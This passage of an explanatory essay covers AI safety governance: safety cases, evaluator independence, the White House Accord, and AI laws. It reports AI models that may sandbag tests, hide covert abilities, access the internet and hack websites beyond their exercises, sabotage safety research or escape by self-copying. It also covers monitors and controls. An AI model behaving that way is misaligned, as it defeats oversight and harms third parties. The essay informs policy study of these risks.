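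Anterola and colleagues could not find a limit for biological weapons, which suggests that the Forum is right about the difficulty. But a developer who can't estimate a risk hasn't shown that it is low. Critics conclude that developers should have to show this before going ahead. Russell describes the *Statement on Superintelligence* as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction. Scher and colleagues add that accepting even a 10% chance of extinction would be "wholly inconsistent" with how society manages other dangers.

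Requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe leaves open how much proof is enough. No developer could meet Russell's ceiling with today's methods, so making it the standard would amount to a ban. Some critics want a ban, but they then have to justify its downsides, including delayed medical advances and the risk that a less careful country keeps developing AGI.

Koessler and colleagues make the less drastic proposal that, while risk estimates remain unreliable, a high estimate should inform the release decision but not determine it. For example, a high estimate might require the company to notify a regulator who could veto the release, or to carry out further tests with outside experts.

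Regulators could also decide in advance to act on the upper end of an estimate. Suppose independent assessors put the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe between one in a million and one in 100. Treating the risk as one in 100 gives the developer a reason to pay for research that narrows the range. The developer would do better to leave the risk uncertain if the regulator waited for a reliable estimate before setting any limit.

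## Safety cases, outside evaluators and the law

A developer that has to show its model is safe needs to combine test scores, security records and expert opinion into an argument that others can check. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Britain has required one from every offshore oil and gas installation since the early 1990s, after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator explains why it believes the installation is safe, and the regulator decides whether to accept the explanation.

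A safety case starts with a top claim about one system in one kind of use. It then sets out sub-claims that would together make the top claim true, and gives evidence for each. An honest safety case also lists any remaining reasons a sub-claim could be false despite the evidence.

### A case built on inability

The UK AI Security Institute has helped adapt safety cases to AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, chooses test tasks that represent the hard parts of those attacks, sets the test conditions, and explains how the results support the overall claim.

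The same steps work for biology. A developer might claim that releasing its model won't materially help someone with no training in biology to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon. The simplest argument for this claim is that the model isn't capable enough to help.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Experts know where a novice would get stuck | Interviews with specialists and studies of past attempts | There may be a route that nobody thought of |
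| The tests cover those points | Written questions and supervised laboratory exercises with harmless materials | Good answers on paper may not match useful help at the bench |
| The model gives too little help there to matter | Scores below a limit set in advance, and a trial with novices | A small trial can miss a real effect |
| Testers saw everything the model can do | Tests with refusals removed and extra tools added | The model may have underperformed on purpose |
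| This will stay true after release | Limits on retraining, and a date for repeating the tests | Users may find better ways to use the model |

All five sub-claims have to be true. If the developer is 90% confident in each, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 59% confident that all five are true.

The trial in the third row is hard to design well, because a small trial can miss a large effect. Suppose 100 novices attempt an exercise with the internet alone, another 100 also have the model, and five in each group succeed. With groups this small, that result is compatible with the model making no difference, but also with it raising the success rate from 5% to about 11%. To rule out a doubling, the developer would need a much larger trial, or an exercise that more people can complete.

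### When the model passes the threshold

The argument from inability fails at the third row once a model passes the capability threshold. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed three of OpenAI's four test thresholds for a High rating in biology, so OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was safe because it was too weak to help. Passing a threshold doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because answering questions about virology is easier than guiding a beginner through months of laboratory work.

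The top claim can stay the same, but it now depends on safeguards. The developer needs to show that the model refuses dangerous requests or that filters block its answers, that every conversation passes through those filters, that nobody can steal the model and remove them, and that staff will find and fix new ways around them quickly enough.

This case is harder to maintain because ability is mostly a property of one finished model, whereas safeguards depend on what attackers discover and how carefully the company runs its systems. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, for example, its classifiers may have worked as well as they did in testing, but they didn't cover the contractors' conversations, so a different sub-claim was false. Anthropic retroactively raised its rating of this danger, though still no higher than "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*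 (2026).

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and then estimate how many would-be attackers that effort would put off. Some invented numbers show how the estimate might go. Suppose 1,000 novices a year would try to make a weapon, and an unprotected model would raise each one's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000:

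1,000 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.09 extra attacks a year

If safeguards stop 95% of the help, 0.0045 extra attacks a year remain, or about one every 220 years. If each attack killed 10,000 people, that would average 45 deaths a year.

The developer still can't finish the argument, because its top claim was that the model wouldn't "materially" help. Someone has to decide whether 45 expected deaths a year is material, and more testing won't settle that.

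### A published risk report

Anthropic's series of risk reports is probably the closest thing to a public safety case from a leading developer. The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Anthropic found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that its summer 2025 models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, and its section on misalignment consists of numbered claims, which Mowshowitz goes through one by one in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

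Anthropic divides the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. Each part of the risk is then a product:

risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic estimates the terms in words rather than numbers. For instance, it judges widespread severe misalignment "very unlikely" and safeguards "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if such misalignment exists. Mowshowitz rejects the second judgement, arguing that misalignment that widespread would already have had to escape detection, so the safeguards would probably have missed it.

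Much of the argument depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic accepts that several later claims fail if this one is false. Its evidence is that the models do badly at hiding their reasoning and actions in tests, but a model with strong covert abilities might recognise a test and hide its abilities. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but will become less so.

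He is more sceptical of the claim that Anthropic would notice if something went wrong. In one evaluation, its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. The company discovered this only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

Anthropic concludes that its claims would support a rating of "very low" but chooses "low" because it might be wrong about them. Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating despite his objections. Numbering the claims makes the disagreement more productive because a critic can point to exactly which one he rejects.

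### Arguing toward the wanted conclusion

People who write a safety case usually know which conclusion their employer wants. In the best-known failure of a safety case, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the exercise largely as paperwork.

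Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage engineers to look for evidence that a system is safe, because that is what they are asked to show. She proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

AI developers can make the same mistake. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which made the results look slightly more reassuring. This was probably an accident, but an author who expects a safe result is less likely to catch such errors.

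A list of threats can also make a developer's safeguards look more complete than they are. Anthropic's August report covers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or escaping by copying itself elsewhere. Mowshowitz objects that answers to these eight dangers are little evidence of protection against a ninth, because Anthropic designed them with those eight in mind. It would be better evidence if the safeguards also stopped an attack their designers had never considered.

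Several remedies follow from this. A second team can write the case against release, with the same access to data and with credit for succeeding. The developer can state before testing which results would defeat each sub-claim. An outside reviewer can judge the argument separately from its conclusion, to catch weak arguments for correct conclusions. METR did this with the February report. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but accepted the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests.

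In August, Anthropic tried a more unusual remedy by including Claude's own review of the report. Claude raised a real concern, that a developer who knows what it will measure tends to improve the measured result. But a model isn't an ideal judge of evidence about whether models like it can be trusted.

### Tests before release

Experts agreed on the need for outside scrutiny well before developers allowed much of it. In 2023 GovAI asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society about 50 practices that AGI developers might adopt, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with every practice, and 98% agreed at least somewhat with third-party audits of models (*Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*). The 41 people who didn't reply might have been less enthusiastic. Even taken at face value, the result shows that experts supported audits but doesn't establish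 what would cause a model to fail one.

Outside evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release by trying to make it do something dangerous. Governments also run such tests. In May 2026 the United States signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). President Trump then ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews by 1 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published the framework, so the public can't tell what result would worry the reviewers. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company not briefed on the framework would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

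Tests like these can find problems that a developer missed or played down. The UK institute's tests of Astra, for instance, found that it sometimes attacked targets outside its exercise. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough:

- A model can do serious damage inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.
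- Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.
- Models may recognise that they are in a test.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first of these, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during development.

Auditors use logs, internal messages and interviews to check whether a company did what it said it would do. They could have discovered that Anthropic's classifiers weren't covering contractors, which questioning the model would not have revealed. An embedded evaluator can both test the model and audit the company, and works inside the company long enough to see decisions before they are final.

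### What METR and Anthropic have arranged

In 2025, METR reviewed drafts of Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report, with and without redactions (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). In September 2026, Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing access. They would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

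The first partner was the consulting company Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and that there is no settled way to pay them.

METR's team followed on 15 October. Six of its employees now have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. METR may then disclose that it removed something and whether its findings depended on it.

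Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture doesn't quite fit the spirit of that rule, because it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI.

The sharpest criticism of METR's role came before the team moved in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is small, its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. METR itself disclosed those ties and the fact that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to recuse itself from auditing Anthropic.

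METR's record counts against the suggestion that it is too friendly. It rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's reports and later wrote that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whose powers come from the law. Ending access would damage Anthropic's reputation, which is a deterrent, but a weaker one than the law.

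OpenAI has not gone as far. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but finds the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. He hopes they are a first step towards it.

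### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its agreements as a way of honouring the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of checks:

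1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team that confirms the controls are working and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

This arrangement is sensible, and large companies already use a similar one for their accounts. But financial auditors check those accounts against accounting standards. The equivalent safety standards don't exist yet, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop them.

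Under a more definite term of the accord, companies should make sure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Taken literally, this allows no such incidents, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed some before they signed. The accord sets no penalty for further incidents.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) also took self-policing to be one of the accord's main terms.

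### What an evaluator can confirm

An evaluator with good access can settle many factual questions. The hard ones are those for which nobody has set a limit.

| Question | What an evaluator could do |
|---|---|
| Did the filters cover every conversation? | Check the logs and answer yes or no |
| How often do monitors catch staged sabotage? | Measure it, within a margin that shrinks as the number of trials grows |
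| Has AI doubled the pace of the company's research? | Estimate it, with wide uncertainty |
| Is the catastrophic risk "low"? | Say whether they would use the same word |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | Nothing, until someone says how much risk is acceptable |

The question about research speed shows how useful a number is. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the threshold in its policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

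METR could make that criticism because Anthropic, unlike Google, had committed to a figure. But Anthropic's threshold lacks a rule for results too uncertain to place above or below it. A company needs such a rule when the uncertainty is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. It could, for example, treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules that out.

On the broader question, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low. This is some evidence for the claim, because METR saw private data and has disagreed with the company before. But no figure was attached to "low", so the two may have meant very different levels of risk.

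METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could help set standards, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators are.

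Anthropic's redactions show how far practice is from that. A committee of British MPs asked about the material removed from METR's November report, and on 4 December White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, declined to provide it. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

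The reason has some merit, since publishing a method for faster AI research could worsen the danger METR was measuring. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator or a government body with no stake in METR's conclusion. The public would still have to trust those who had seen the evidence, but would no longer depend on one small organisation.

### What the law makes developers specify

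Legislators can give an evaluator powers that a company can't take back, and they could also set the limit themselves. So far they have mostly required developers to write down their own limits.

The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk acceptance criterion. Its AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, and their developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. For each serious risk, a company that signs the Code must define "measurable" tiers, usually levels of model ability, or explain which other criteria it will use. It must also justify how it will use these to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and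 nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, but the EU's AI Office can question that decision. Signatories send the office their full frameworks but need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps reduce the risk. Regulators may therefore have seen criteria that the public hasn't.

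California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

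Those figures specify the size of the harm but not how likely it may be. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous abilities. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It set no numerical limit on the risk, but courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness, so a judge could have decided that a developer had accepted too much risk. Legislators and the governor, who signed the bill that December, agreed to changes that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's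 law.

| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Size of harm | No single figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same as California |
| Developer must specify | Measurable tiers or other acceptance criteria | Its approach to thresholds and safeguards | Its approach to thresholds and safeguards |
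| Who sets the acceptable risk | The developer, with reasons | The developer | The developer |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of the three sets the acceptable level of risk. The American laws make a developer's own promises enforceable, which they weren't before. If a company's framework commits it to halting development at some threshold and it continues anyway, California's attorney general can seek a fine. But the company can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

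This gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that misses a published figure has plainly broken its framework, but it could argue about what a promise of "acceptable" risk meant. xAI deleted its two numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, but deleting them reduced the company's legal exposure.

Current proposals deal more with who assesses AI safety than with the safety limit itself. In September, Lehane announced OpenAI's support for two bills that California's legislature had already passed. SB 813 would create a process for recognising qualified independent assessors, and AB 1405 would set rules for the registration and independence of AI auditors. Under Amodei's principles for a federal law, evaluators would be compulsory and the government could block models. Under any of these proposals, an assessor could have a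 legal right to see the evidence but only the developer's own standard to judge it by.
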